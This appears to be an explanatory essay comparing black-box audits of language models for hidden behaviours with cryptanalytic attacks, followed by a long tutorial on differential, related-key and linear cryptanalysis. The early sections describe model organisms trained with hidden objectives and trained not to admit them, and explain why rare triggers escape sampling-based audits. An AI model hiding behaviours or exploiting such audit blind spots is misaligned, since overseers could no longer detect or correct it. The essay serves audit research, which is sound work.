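# What black-box auditing of language models could borrow from the methods of cryptanalysis

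## What a black-box audit and an attack on a cipher have in common

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a black-box audit of a language model, the auditor sends it text and reads the text that comes back, but cannot see the computation in between. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, have worked under much the same restriction for far longer. They may have only a cipher's inputs and outputs from which to learn something about the secret inside. Language models work quite differently from ciphers, but the auditor's job is similar to the cryptanalyst's.

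Suppose an auditor is limited to three thousand exchanges with a model and must then say whether it hides a behaviour, such as steering users towards one company's products when they mention a certain city. Nobody has told the auditor whether a hidden behaviour exists or what it might be. What a cryptanalyst could teach the auditor depends on how much their problems have in common.

### The auditor's problem

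*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, query it and analyse the outputs. White-box access, as the paper defines it, also lets the auditor inspect the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), and retrain the model. Some auditors have access between the two, such as those who can also see the probability the model gave each possible next word. Casper and colleagues found that outside auditors of leading models had mostly worked with black-box access, which they argue is not enough for a rigorous audit.

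A query is one input and the output it produces. If the auditor sends "Which bank should I use?" and gets a reply, that is one query. Sending the same question again counts as a second query. It may be worth the money, because a model usually generates text partly at random and can give a different answer. The query budget is the number of queries the auditor can afford.

A hidden behaviour is something a model does under some conditions, does not disclose, and may never do in ordinary testing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models, each built to have one of fourteen such behaviours. Flattery, one of the fourteen, appears in many replies, while a secret geopolitical loyalty may surface only in specific contexts. The condition that brings out a hidden behaviour is its trigger. If the trigger for a secret loyalty is a question about a border dispute,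 an auditor who asks only about cooking and tax law will see nothing odd.

Researchers deliberately train a known flaw into some models so that they can test methods of finding it. They call these models model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Nobody has a list of an ordinary model's flaws, so researchers can't measure how often an audit misses one. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes training a model to have a hidden objective and giving it to teams of researchers who did not know what the objective was.

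Sheshadri and colleagues found that their model organisms often admitted to the behaviour when simply asked. To make harder test cases, they used another model to write prompts that drew out such admissions, then trained the model organisms not to give the behaviour away. This search was a form of red-teaming, which means looking, by hand or with another model, for inputs that make a model misbehave or, in this case, admit to the behaviour. Red-teaming and auditing overlap a good deal, but a red-teamer needs only one bad output to succeed, whereas an auditor has to report on the model. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a study of fairness audits on a limited budget, treats an audit as a way to estimate a quantity and its uncertainty rather than as a hunt for failures.

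The most useful statement an auditor can make is that the model has a particular behaviour. In AuditBench, the investigator, a language model with tools, makes ten final guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeds if any one is right. This rule is lenient because the investigator doesn't have to say which guess is correct. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that three teams in Anthropic's exercise uncovered the model's hidden objective, but their methods included analysis of the model's internals and training data, so this was not a purely black-box success.

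An auditor may instead detect that a model differs from a trusted reference model, such as the version a regulator approved last month, without being able to say how. The evidence is that the two models' outputs differ by more than chance would explain.

If the auditor finds nothing, that result means little unless the number of queries is reported with it. If one in 100,000 randomly drawn prompts meets the trigger, the chance that 3,000 prompts all miss it is 0.99999^3000, or about 97 per cent. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a general limit for models whose trigger is rare in testing and common in use. Let m be the number of queries and ε the chance that each one meets the trigger. As long as mε, the expected number of hits, stays below some fixed constant, no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate how risky the model will be in use.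 Auditors can search for the trigger instead of sampling at random, but the search is resource-intensive. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a way to avoid that search, but it requires retraining part of the model, which a black-box auditor cannot do.

### The cryptanalyst's problem

A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a fixed-size block of text, the plaintext, into another block of the same size, the ciphertext. The best-known block cipher today is the one in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). AES works on 128-bit blocks, with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Under any one key, each plaintext has exactly one ciphertext and no two plaintexts share one, so the key in effect selects one huge lookup table from a very large collection.

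Only the key is secret. Knudsen (1994), in *Block Ciphers*, sets this down as Kerckhoffs's assumption: the enemy knows every detail of the enciphering process except the value of the key. What the enemy knows, then, includes the rounds. Most block ciphers apply one fairly weak scrambling step many times over, and each application is a round. In Knudsen's notation,

Cᵢ = g(Cᵢ₋₁, Kᵢ), for i = 1, …, r

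where C₀ is the plaintext, g the scrambling step, Kᵢ the key for that round, r the number of rounds and Cᵣ the finished ciphertext. AES has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key.

Cryptanalysts usually start with a version of the cipher that has fewer rounds and try to work upwards. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) lists the most significant attacks on AES, which show how much more data an attack needs as rounds are added. An attack on five rounds needs 2¹¹·³ plaintexts with their ciphertexts, or about 2,500, which is within reach of the auditor with three thousand queries. An attack on seven of the ten rounds of the 128-bit version needs 2⁹⁷, a thirty-digit number. The rounds that the best attacks can't reach are the cipher's security margin. AI now contributes to work on reduced-round ciphers. In July 2026 Anthropic published an improved attack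 on reduced-round AES that its model Claude Mythos had produced. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) discusses this attack and one other result.

An attacker's prospects also depend on which texts are available. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has a set of plaintexts and their ciphertexts but did not choose them. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the plaintexts, as someone could with a stolen cipher machine they cannot open. If the attacker can also see each answer before picking the next plaintext, the attack is adaptive. Among the methods that could interest an auditor, linear cryptanalysis can work with known plaintexts, while differential cryptanalysis needs chosen ones, as Heys explains in *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis*. In a simulated differential attack on a small four-round teaching cipher, Heys used 5,000 chosen pairs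 of plaintexts, or 10,000 encryptions, to recover part of the key.

Recovering the whole key is the attacker's greatest success, since it lets the attacker read every message sent under that key. Knudsen calls this a total break and ranks several lesser successes below it. An attacker might build a working substitute for the cipher without learning the key, or read one message that the sender never revealed. The lowest success is "information deduction", in which the attacker only learns something new about the key or the texts.

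Cryptographers also want a cipher's output to look random, a requirement with no direct connection to reading messages. According to Mouha, when NIST invited designs for AES, one of the criteria was how far a cipher's output was "indistinguishable from a random permutation on the input block". A random permutation is a random function that never gives two inputs the same output, like the earlier lookup table with its entries in random order. Suppose one box contains the cipher with an unknown key and another contains such a table. An attacker who can use queries to tell which box is which has distinguished the cipher from random, possibly without learning any of the key. Mouha gives a case where this matters. Some devices prove their identity by encrypting a random number that the other party sends. If the cipher is distinguishable from random, someone who has collected enough of these exchanges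 can predict the answer to a new one more often than by guessing.

### The two settings side by side

| | Attack on a block cipher | Black-box audit of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | The key; the design is public | A behaviour and its trigger, if they exist; the weights are out of sight too |
| Allowed queries | Known, chosen or adaptively chosen plaintexts | Prompts of the auditor's choice, usually adaptive; sometimes only records of other people's conversations |
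| Full goal | Recover the key | Describe the behaviour and, ideally, the trigger |
| Lesser goal | Distinguish the cipher from a random permutation | Detect a difference from a reference model |
| Measure of cost | Plaintext–ciphertext pairs, computing time, memory | Queries or tokens, money, time spent judging the answers |

A black-box audit most resembles an attack on a cipher in how queries are made. Anyone with an account on a chat service can type a prompt, read the answer and decide what to ask next, as an adaptive chosen-plaintext attacker does. Knudsen regards chosen-text attacks as the most powerful kind but unrealistic in many applications, because it is hard to trick a legitimate sender into encrypting nonsense. Auditors don't have this difficulty because they can query the model themselves.

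Auditors seem to have most to gain from the lesser goal. A cryptanalyst can show that a cipher is flawed without knowing anything about the key, and an auditor might similarly show that a model is not what it should be before having any theory of what is wrong with it. An investigator gets no credit for this on AuditBench, which requires naming the behaviour. The cryptanalyst's standard of comparison is a mathematical object that is already available, but an auditor has to obtain a reference model, and a difference from it may reflect only a routine update.

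Cryptanalysis has much clearer measures of the effort an attack takes than auditing does. Knudsen counts the data an attack needs, the number of encryptions the attacker must carry out and the storage required, and as a rule of thumb takes the largest of the three as the attack's complexity. Anyone can break a cipher with a k-bit key by trying all 2ᵏ keys, so this is the natural benchmark, and an attack is interesting when it does better. Audits have no settled unit of effort. Sheshadri and colleagues stop their investigator after it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting what its tools return, so the number of queries to the model can differ from run to run. Audits also have no benchmark like the 2ᵏ keys, because there are far too many possible prompts to try.

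The language model and the cipher themselves are less alike. A cryptanalyst studies the cipher's published design to decide which plaintexts to send, but a black-box auditor has no such design to study. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors choose prompts by rules of thumb, and that this choice can bias their conclusions. Language models differ from ciphers in other ways too, such as not being designed to look random.

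### Borrowings so far

Little published work argues directly for using cryptanalysis in behavioural auditing, but several related works come close. For example, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) argues that copying a network's weights by querying it is a cryptanalytic problem, though this concerns the network's weights rather than its behaviour.

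Another comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, who want to establish whether somebody trained a model on data that belonged to somebody else. They set the audit up as a game of the kind cryptographers use in their definitions. The trainer picks a secret bit b. If b is 1, the trainer uses the owner's data, possibly after paraphrasing it to cover the traces; if b is 0, the trainer uses unrelated data. The auditor queries the finished model and announces a guess, b′. The auditor's advantage is

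|Pr[b′ = 1 given b = 1] − Pr[b′ = 1 given b = 0]|

which is 0 for an auditor who guesses blindly and 1 for one who is always right. This is the cryptographer's two boxes again, with a model in each. But the question is where the data came from, and Huang and colleagues test their method on medical and legal material, not on hidden behaviours.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, also adopt security games. Early designers defended their ciphers with informal arguments, and people considered a cipher secure until somebody broke it. Formal definitions gave the field a way to measure security, and Villa and colleagues want the same for AI systems. They borrow cryptography's definitions but not its attack techniques. The framework in *Pseudointelligence* (2023) starts from pseudorandomness, the idea that a source is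 random enough if a particular observer cannot tell it from true randomness. A coin toss is random enough for somebody relying on eyesight but not for somebody with sensors and a fast computer. Similarly, an evaluation of a model has to specify the evaluator, much as a verdict of "nothing found" has to specify the budget.

*FLIPS* (2026) comes closest to using cryptographers' actual tools. It applies NIST's standard suite of randomness tests to supposedly random sequences produced by language models, and identifies a model by its particular failures. A regulator who recognises a model this way can reuse the result of an earlier audit. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) instead gives language models 191 tasks in breaking cryptographic schemes, which measures their abilities but doesn't show how to audit them.

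Anyone judging whether cryptanalysis can help behavioural auditing must therefore gather evidence from research with other aims: experiments that change one part of a prompt, statistical tests on commercial model services, comparisons between versions of a model, and blind audits of model organisms.

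## How differential and related-key attacks work

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker chooses pairs of plaintexts that differ in a particular way, obtains their ciphertexts and looks at how those differ. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out the method in the late 1980s. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* explains that they named it after what it analyses, which is how the difference between two related plaintexts evolves as the cipher encrypts them under the same key. In related-key attacks, the keys can differ as well.

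### Why the unknown key cancels

The usual measure of difference is XOR, written ⊕. It compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001. XORing any string with itself gives all zeros.

Many ciphers also use XOR to mix the key into the text. If a and b are two texts partway through encryption and k is the key for that round, then

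(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

because the two copies of k cancel. The attacker can't work out a ⊕ k or b ⊕ k, but does know how they differ. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, contrasts this with trying to follow a single plaintext through DES, the US standard cipher before AES. Unknown key bits enter at every S-box, and the attacker soon loses the thread.

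S-boxes, short for substitution boxes, are small published lookup tables that replace a few bits at a time. They are the main obstacle to following a difference, because the output difference depends on the actual inputs, which the attacker doesn't know. A round also rearranges the bits, but the attacker can predict where that moves a difference. The attack relies on some S-box output differences being more likely than others.

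### One S-box, worked through

Bogdanov, Knudsen and colleagues, in *PRESENT*, describe a cipher for very small devices such as radio tags. Its S-box takes four bits and returns four bits. In hexadecimal, where one digit from 0 to F stands for four bits, it turns 0 into C and 1 into 5, for example. Two inputs have difference 1 if they differ only in their last bit. The sixteen inputs form eight such pairs:

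| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | C, 5 | 9 |
| 2, 3 | 6, B | D |
| 4, 5 | 9, 0 | 9 |
| 6, 7 | A, D | 7 |
| 8, 9 | 3, E | D |
| A, B | F, 8 | 7 |
| C, D | 4, 7 | 3 |
| E, F | 1, 2 | 3 |

Output difference 9 occurs for 4 of the 16 inputs (0, 1, 4 and 5), so the differential "input difference 1, output difference 9" has probability 1/4. Output differences D, 7 and 3 are equally likely, and the other twelve never occur. If the output differences were spread evenly, each of the fifteen non-zero ones would occur about 1/15 of the time.

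A toy cipher with a four-bit block shows how this gives away a key. It XORs the plaintext P with a key k₁, applies the S-box S and XORs the result with a second key k₂:

ciphertext = S(P ⊕ k₁) ⊕ k₂

Suppose k₁ is 7 and k₂ is 4, both unknown to the attacker. The attacker sends 2 and 3 and gets back 4 and D, whose difference is 9. Since k₂ cancels, the S-box outputs also differed by 9, so the S-box input for 2 was 0, 1, 4 or 5. That input is 2 ⊕ k₁, so this one pair narrows k₁ from sixteen candidates to four: 2 ⊕ 0 = 2, 2 ⊕ 1 = 3, 2 ⊕ 4 = 6 and 2 ⊕ 5 = 7.

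Next the attacker sends 8 and 9 and gets back 6 and 5, which differ by 3. By the same reasoning, k₁ is 4, 5, 6 or 7, which leaves only 6 and 7. More pairs with input difference 1 can't separate these two, because changing the last bit of the key only swaps the two S-box inputs. Plaintexts 0 and 2 have input difference 2, and their ciphertexts, 9 and 4, differ by D. Only the S-box inputs 5 and 7 produce that output difference from an input difference of 2, so k₁ is 5 or 7. Since 5 was already ruled out, k₁ is 7. The attacker can then compute S(2 ⊕ 7) = 0 and XOR it with 4, the ciphertext of plaintext 2, to find that k₂ is 4.

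*Differential Cryptanalysis* (Biham, 2014) lists the inputs to each DES S-box that produce a given output difference from a given input difference. Each S-box takes six bits and returns four. In one S-box, input difference 01 leads to output difference F for only four of the 64 inputs, so a pair with these differences cuts the candidates for six key bits from 64 to four. An attacker can compute all the lists in advance from the published S-box tables.

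### From one round to many

The attacker in the toy example could see the S-box's output difference directly. In a cipher with many rounds, only the first input and the last output are visible, so the attacker has to predict the differences in between. A prediction that specifies a difference for every round is called a characteristic. A differential specifies only the input and output differences.

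PRESENT has a 64-bit block. In each of its 31 rounds, sixteen copies of the S-box work side by side, and a fixed permutation then rearranges the 64 bits. An S-box is active if its two inputs differ. An inactive S-box receives the same input twice and returns the same output twice, so it doesn't lower the probability of the difference the attacker predicts.

Bogdanov and colleagues give a characteristic that repeats every two rounds. It starts with difference 1 at each of the last two S-boxes. Each turns this into difference 3 with probability 1/4, as in the table. The permutation carries the changed bits to two S-boxes of the next round, where each has input difference 3. An S-box turns difference 3 into difference 1 for 2 of 16 inputs, or with probability 1/8. If both do so, the permutation carries the changed bits back to where they started. The whole sequence has probability

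1/4 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/1,024 = 2⁻¹⁰

Going through it twice covers four rounds, with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Multiplying like this treats the S-boxes as statistically independent. Coppersmith admits that they are not, but says the assumption simplifies the analysis without materially affecting the result. Bogdanov and colleagues tested the two-round characteristic with 100 independent subkeys and 2²³ (about eight million) chosen pairs, and it occurred at the predicted rate.

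A pair that follows the whole characteristic is a right pair. If the characteristic has probability p and the attacker encrypts N pairs, the expected number of right pairs is Np. The chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ

If a characteristic holds with probability p, testing 1/p pairs gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one follows it, and testing 3/p pairs gives a 95 per cent chance. The number of pairs needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/p, from about a thousand for PRESENT's two-round characteristic to about a million for the four-round version.

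Differential attacks need so few pairs because a right pair is easy to recognize. In a 64-bit block, a particular output difference would occur by chance only about once in 2⁶⁴ pairs, so even a single occurrence is strong evidence. Linear attacks look for a relation that would hold half the time by chance, and the amount of data they need grows as 1/bias².

Designers use the same arithmetic to show that a cipher resists the attack. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that any characteristic over five rounds of PRESENT has at least ten active S-boxes. A 25-round characteristic therefore has at least fifty, each with probability at most 1/4, so its probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A 64-bit block has only 2⁶⁴ plaintexts, so the attacker would run out of them long before expecting a right pair. But the bound applies only to individual characteristics. Several can share the same starting and ending differences,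 and their probabilities then add up to a likelier differential. Bogdanov and colleagues saw no sign of a significant effect of this kind in their experiment, but describe measuring it as complex and slow.

### The attack on DES

DES has a 64-bit block, a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds. Each round mixes one half of the block with key bits, passes it through eight S-boxes and XORs the result into the other half. Trying all the keys takes about 2⁵⁵ encryptions, because a symmetry in the cipher halves the work. For more than fifteen years, nobody published a faster attack. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) describes one that needs 2⁴⁷ plaintexts and a computing time of 2³⁷.

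Their characteristic also repeats every two rounds. In one round of each pair, the half of the block that enters the S-boxes has no difference, so the prediction always holds. In the other, it holds with probability about 1/234. Thirteen rounds include six of this second kind, so the prediction holds through all thirteen with probability about (1/234)⁶, or 2⁻⁴⁷·². The attacker uses the two rounds after these thirteen to work out the key.

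That covers fifteen of the sixteen rounds. Biham and Shamir put the remaining round at the start, because extending the characteristic to cover it would have lowered the probability to 2⁻⁵⁵·¹ and made the attack slower than trying every key. They chose plaintexts in groups of 2¹³, or 8,192, each containing 2²⁴ useful pairs. Whatever the first round does, exactly 2¹² of those pairs come out with the difference the characteristic requires. The extra round therefore doesn't lower the characteristic's probability, although the attacker can't tell which 2¹² pairs have that difference.

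Most wrong pairs are easy to discard. The two ciphertexts of a right pair must agree in twenty particular bits, so the attacker sorts the ciphertexts by those bits and keeps the pairs that match. About sixteen pairs survive in each group, and further checks against the S-box tables leave an average of 1.19 per group.

In earlier versions of the attack, the attacker used each surviving pair to derive possible values of certain key bits, and counted how often each value came up. Right pairs always produce the correct value along with some wrong ones, while wrong pairs produce random values, so given enough pairs the correct value has the highest count. For fifteen rounds of DES, this needed up to 2⁴² counters. In the newer version, the attacker derives complete candidate keys from each pair and tests them immediately. The first right pair is enough to find the key, and the attack needs almost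 no memory.

The number of chosen plaintexts needed to break DES follows the 1/p rule. Ten rounds need 2²⁴, twelve 2³¹, fourteen 2³⁹ and the full sixteen 2⁴⁷. Every two extra rounds multiply the number needed by roughly 234. According to Biham and Shamir, an attacker who stops at 2⁴⁰ plaintexts still has about a 1 per cent chance of success against all sixteen rounds.

The attack needs far fewer plaintexts when the attacker can choose them. An attacker who only observes them must wait for pairs with the right difference to occur by chance. For full DES that takes 2⁵⁵·¹ plaintexts, slightly worse than trying every key. Restrictions on the possible plaintexts can also interfere. The attack doesn't work directly on plaintexts consisting only of ASCII characters (ordinary letters, digits and punctuation), because two such texts can't have the required difference. Biham and Shamir had to use other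 characteristics for those.

Coppersmith considers the attack infeasible in practice because it needs a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen plaintext. He objects to comparing this with 2⁵⁶ trial encryptions, which attackers can run on their own hardware. A query to someone else's machine is usually much harder to get than a computation on one's own.

DES resisted differential cryptanalysis so well partly because its designers already knew about the attack. Coppersmith, one of the designers, writes that the IBM team understood it by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They required that, for any non-zero input difference to an S-box, at most 8 of the 32 input pairs with that difference give the same output difference. They also required that changing a single input bit change at least two output bits, which helps spread a difference to more S-boxes.

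IBM kept these rules secret after discussions with the National Security Agency, because publishing them would have revealed the technique. Many people suspected the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness. Coppersmith had an interest in dispelling this suspicion, but anyone can check the published S-boxes against the rules, and outsiders had already worked out several of them.

### Truncated, higher-order and impossible differentials

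A truncated differential predicts only part of the output difference. In the table above, the possible output differences for input difference 1 are 3, 7, 9 and D. All four are odd, so the last output bit always changes. The attacker has only a one-in-four chance of predicting the whole difference but can predict that one bit with certainty. Bogdanov and colleagues use this to extend their characteristic by two rounds without lowering its probability. After those rounds, the difference can affect only one known bit in each group of four, so 48 of the 64 bits must agree. They still expected truncated differentials to be of little use against PRESENT, because the probability of the characteristic over the earlier rounds remains too low.

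Higher-order differentials use more than two plaintexts. A second-order difference XORs the four outputs for x, x ⊕ a, x ⊕ b and x ⊕ a ⊕ b, and each further order doubles the number of inputs. If a function's output bits are polynomials of degree d in its input bits, then every difference of order d + 1 is zero. The PRESENT S-box has degree 3, so its third-order differences do not depend on the starting point. The outputs for inputs 0 to 7 XOR to A, as do those for 8 to F. In the toy cipher, the eight ciphertexts of plaintexts 0 to 7 therefore XOR to A under every key. Knudsen turned this idea into attacks in 1994, and cryptanalysts later used it to break a cipher whose designers had proved it immune to ordinary differential cryptanalysis.

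An impossible differential has probability zero. For example, the PRESENT S-box never turns a one-bit input difference into a one-bit output difference. If an impossible differential covers all but the last round, the attacker can guess the last round's key and decrypt that round for a pair of ciphertexts. If this gives the impossible difference, the guess is wrong. With enough pairs, few candidate keys remain. Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir found such differentials by predicting differences with certainty, both forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the ciphertext, and looking for contradictions where the predictions met in the middle. They used the method against 31 of the 32 rounds of Skipjack, a cipher designed by the National Security Agency.

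### Several keys with a known relation

In a related-key attack, the attacker can query the same cipher under two or more secret keys, knowing only how the keys are related. In the simplest case, the second key is K ⊕ ΔK, where K is the first key and the attacker knows or chooses ΔK. The weak point is often the key schedule, the procedure that derives a key for each round from the main key.

The original attack in Biham's *New Types of Cryptanalytic Attacks Using Related Keys* works on ciphers that derive each round key from the previous ones by the same rule. For a key with round keys K₁, K₂, K₃, …, there may then be a second key with round keys K₂, K₃, K₄, …. Suppose the attacker finds two plaintexts such that encrypting the first for one round under the first key produces the second. If the second plaintext is then encrypted under the second key, the two encryptions go through identical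 steps, one round apart. Their ciphertexts are also one round apart, so the attacker can compare them and has to break only a single round, and adding more rounds to the cipher does not protect it.

Biham applied this to LOKI89, a cipher that resembles DES. The attacker encrypts 2¹⁶ plaintexts under each of two related keys, which makes 2³² possible pairings and gives a good chance that at least one meets the 32-bit condition. The attack took a few seconds on a personal computer of the time. DES is safe from it because its key schedule shifts the key by different amounts in different rounds. Biham found that a constant shift of two bits would have made DES vulnerable.

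Biham acknowledges that Knudsen had the basic idea independently. Knudsen's *Cryptanalysis of LOKI91*, which went online in 2003 but which Biham was already citing in 1993, uses relations between keys to speed up the search for a single unknown key. With about 2³³ chosen plaintexts, the attacker can search the keys of LOKI91 almost four times as fast.

Biham, Dunkelman and Keller, in *A Unified Approach to Related-Key Attacks*, credit John Kelsey and colleagues with combining related keys and differential cryptanalysis. A related-key differential specifies a plaintext difference ΔP, a key difference ΔK and a ciphertext difference ΔC, and its probability is

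Pr[E_K(P) ⊕ E_{K ⊕ ΔK}(P ⊕ ΔP) = ΔC]

where E_K is encryption under the key K. The keys no longer cancel, since (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k ⊕ Δk) = a ⊕ b ⊕ Δk. This helps the attacker. If the round-key difference Δk equals the text difference a ⊕ b, the result is zero. The S-boxes then receive identical inputs, and that round costs nothing. TEA, a small cipher with 64 rounds, has a related-key differential over 60 of them with probability 2⁻³⁰. As Biham and colleagues report, this is enough to break the whole cipher with about 2³² chosen plaintexts.

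The best-known result of this kind is an attack on AES with a 256-bit key. In *Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009) give an attack on all fourteen rounds that works for every key. It takes 2⁹⁹·⁵ plaintexts and ciphertexts and about as much time, whereas trying every key would take 2²⁵⁶ trials. They later reduced the figure to 2⁹⁹. They also broke the 192-bit version, in 2¹⁷⁶ time.

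They used a boomerang attack, which replaces one long differential with two short ones. The attacker encrypts a pair of plaintexts, changes both ciphertexts by a fixed difference and decrypts the results, hoping that the two new plaintexts have the same difference as the original pair. If the differentials for the two halves of the cipher have probabilities p and q, this happens with probability p²q². The two halves together cover nearly the whole cipher, but the key differences cancel so much of the text difference that p is 2⁻³⁰ and q is 2⁻¹⁸, which makes p²q² equal to 2⁻⁹⁶. The attack uses four related keys, one for each of the four plaintexts.

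### Is the threat realistic?

Biryukov and Khovratovich say their attacks are mainly of theoretical interest. They still think designers should take related keys seriously, because people will use a good cipher in many kinds of systems without analysing it again. Resistance to such attacks was also a stated design goal of Rijndael, the cipher that became AES.

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed Rijndael, doubt that the result matters even academically. Their paper *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES* (2012) starts from the relations between keys that the attacker may use. Some relations would let an attacker break any cipher, however well designed. Suppose the attacker can query under both k ⊕ 1 and k + 1. If the last bit of k is 0, these are the same key and every encryption matches; if it is 1, the encryptions almost never match. This reveals one bit of the key, and repeating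 the test with 2, 4, 8 and so on in place of 1 reveals the rest.

Daemen and Rijmen then try to define a set of allowed relations that includes those needed for the AES-256 attack. Their first attempt has the same defect, because an attacker could use it to recover 160 bits of key material from any cipher in about 500 queries. They can fix it only by forbidding exactly the relations that cause the problem while keeping those the AES-256 attack needs, and they call this fix contrived. They still think related-key attacks can be useful as a step towards ordinary ones.

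Their argument is strong against this attack, whose relations involve the internal round keys. It applies less well to simple relations, which do occur in practice. Biham and colleagues mention that most communications between US banks used a protocol that added one to the key after each transaction. They also describe how hackers used a related-key property of TEA against Microsoft's Xbox. The console used TEA to build a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of some data. The data served as the key, so whoever supplied the data could choose how the keys were related.

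Whether related-key attacks are a real threat depends on how people use the cipher. Somebody who encrypts files with randomly generated AES-256 keys gives an attacker no relation between keys to exploit. Bogdanov and colleagues make a similar point about devices whose manufacturer sets the key permanently, which rules out many attacks that depend on changing it.

In *Another New AES Attack*, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had criticised the AES-256 key schedule in 2000, discusses a related-key attack on eleven of the cipher's fourteen rounds. He worries more about the attacks that might follow. He sees no reason to abandon AES, but concludes that its safety margin is much smaller than people had believed and that NIST should add rounds. Boura, Derbez and Funk (2023), in *Related-Key Differential Analysis of the AES*, likewise write that the cipher's immunity to differential attacks does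 not extend to related keys. Other ciphers resist related-key differential attacks better. Emami, Ling and colleagues (2013), in *The Resistance of PRESENT-80 Against Related-Key Differential Attacks*, used a computer search to prove that full PRESENT with an 80-bit key has no related-key differential characteristic with a probability above 2⁻⁶⁴.

Somewhat like a related-key attacker, an auditor who can query an earlier and a later version of a language model has two unknown objects and some knowledge of how they are related.

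### What these attacks assume

All these attacks need a repeatable function, so that any difference between two outputs must come from a difference the attacker introduced. The DES attack works even if the key changes often, as long as both plaintexts in a pair are encrypted under the same key. If the cipher's outputs were partly random, as a language model's usually are, the attacker could no longer pick out a right pair.

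The attacker also needs an exact definition of difference that suits the cipher. XOR works because these ciphers use XOR to mix in the key. With another definition, the key might not cancel, and the attacker would again have to track unknown values.

Differential attacks depend just as much on knowing the cipher's internal structure. Biham and Shamir could calculate the probability p of a characteristic from the published S-boxes before encrypting anything. An attacker without the design would have to find a useful difference by experiment. A 64-bit block has 2⁶⁴ − 1 possible input differences, and testing each one takes about 1/p pairs.

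Finally, the attacker must be able to make many queries. An auditor limited to three thousand queries could form 1,500 pairs. With that many pairs, the chance of at least one right pair for the repeating characteristic is 77 per cent against PRESENT reduced to two rounds, and about 0.14 per cent against four rounds.

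## How linear attacks and statistical distinguishers work

A linear attack uses known plaintexts and their ciphertexts, rather than chosen pairs of plaintexts. The attacker XORs together a few bits at fixed positions in each plaintext and its ciphertext, and counts how often the result is 0. With an ideal cipher, the result would be 0 about half the time. If it is 0 slightly more or less often, the attacker can use the count to learn something about the key. *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) describes an attack of this kind on DES.

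### One biased relation

The PRESENT S-box has a relation that such an attack could use. Its last output bit equals the XOR of its first and last input bits for 12 of the 16 inputs, all except 4, 5, C and D. If these bits had nothing to do with each other, one would expect 8. The bias of a relation is

ε = p − 1/2

where p is the probability that it holds. Here the bias is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. A bias of −1/4 would be just as useful, because the opposite relation would then hold three quarters of the time.

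In the earlier toy cipher, ciphertext = S(P ⊕ k₁) ⊕ k₂, the attacker sees neither the input nor the output of the S-box. But each of those bits is a plaintext or ciphertext bit XORed with a key bit. Moving the key bits to one side gives

P[first] ⊕ P[last] ⊕ C[last] = k₁[first] ⊕ k₁[last] ⊕ k₂[last]

where C is the ciphertext. This also holds with probability 3/4. The right-hand side stays the same as long as the key does, so the attacker works out the left-hand side for each known plaintext and takes the majority. The five plaintexts from the differential attack (0, 2, 3, 8 and 9) give 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the attacker guesses that the three key bits XOR to 1. This is correct, since k₁ is 0111 and k₂ is 0100. With all sixteen plaintexts, the vote would be 12 to 4.

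### The piling-up lemma

To cover several rounds, the attacker XORs together relations in which the output bits of one are the input bits of the next. These shared bits appear twice and cancel, leaving only bits of the plaintext, the ciphertext and the key.

The combined relation holds whenever an even number of its parts fail. With two parts that each hold with probability 3/4, either both hold (9/16) or both fail (1/16), which makes 10/16, a bias of 1/8. Matsui's piling-up lemma gives the bias for any number n of independent relations:

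ε = 2ⁿ⁻¹ × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

Three relations with bias 1/4 therefore combine to a bias of 4 × 1/64 = 1/16.

The lemma can be badly wrong if the relations aren't independent. Suppose two relations each hold three quarters of the time. The lemma predicts that their combination holds 5/8 of the time. But if they always fail on the same inputs, the combination always holds. If they never fail on the same inputs, it holds exactly half the time, which leaves the attacker no bias to exploit.

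Relations in neighbouring rounds are not strictly independent, since one round's output is the next round's input. Cryptanalysts hope that the unknown round keys break up the dependence, and they test their predictions on versions of the cipher with few rounds. In *How Far Can We Go Beyond Linear Cryptanalysis?*, Baignères, Junod and Vaudenay (2004) extend the piling-up lemma to a wider class of attacks. They call the assumption behind their version idealistic and leave open how to find relations that satisfy it.

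### Why the data grow as 1/bias²

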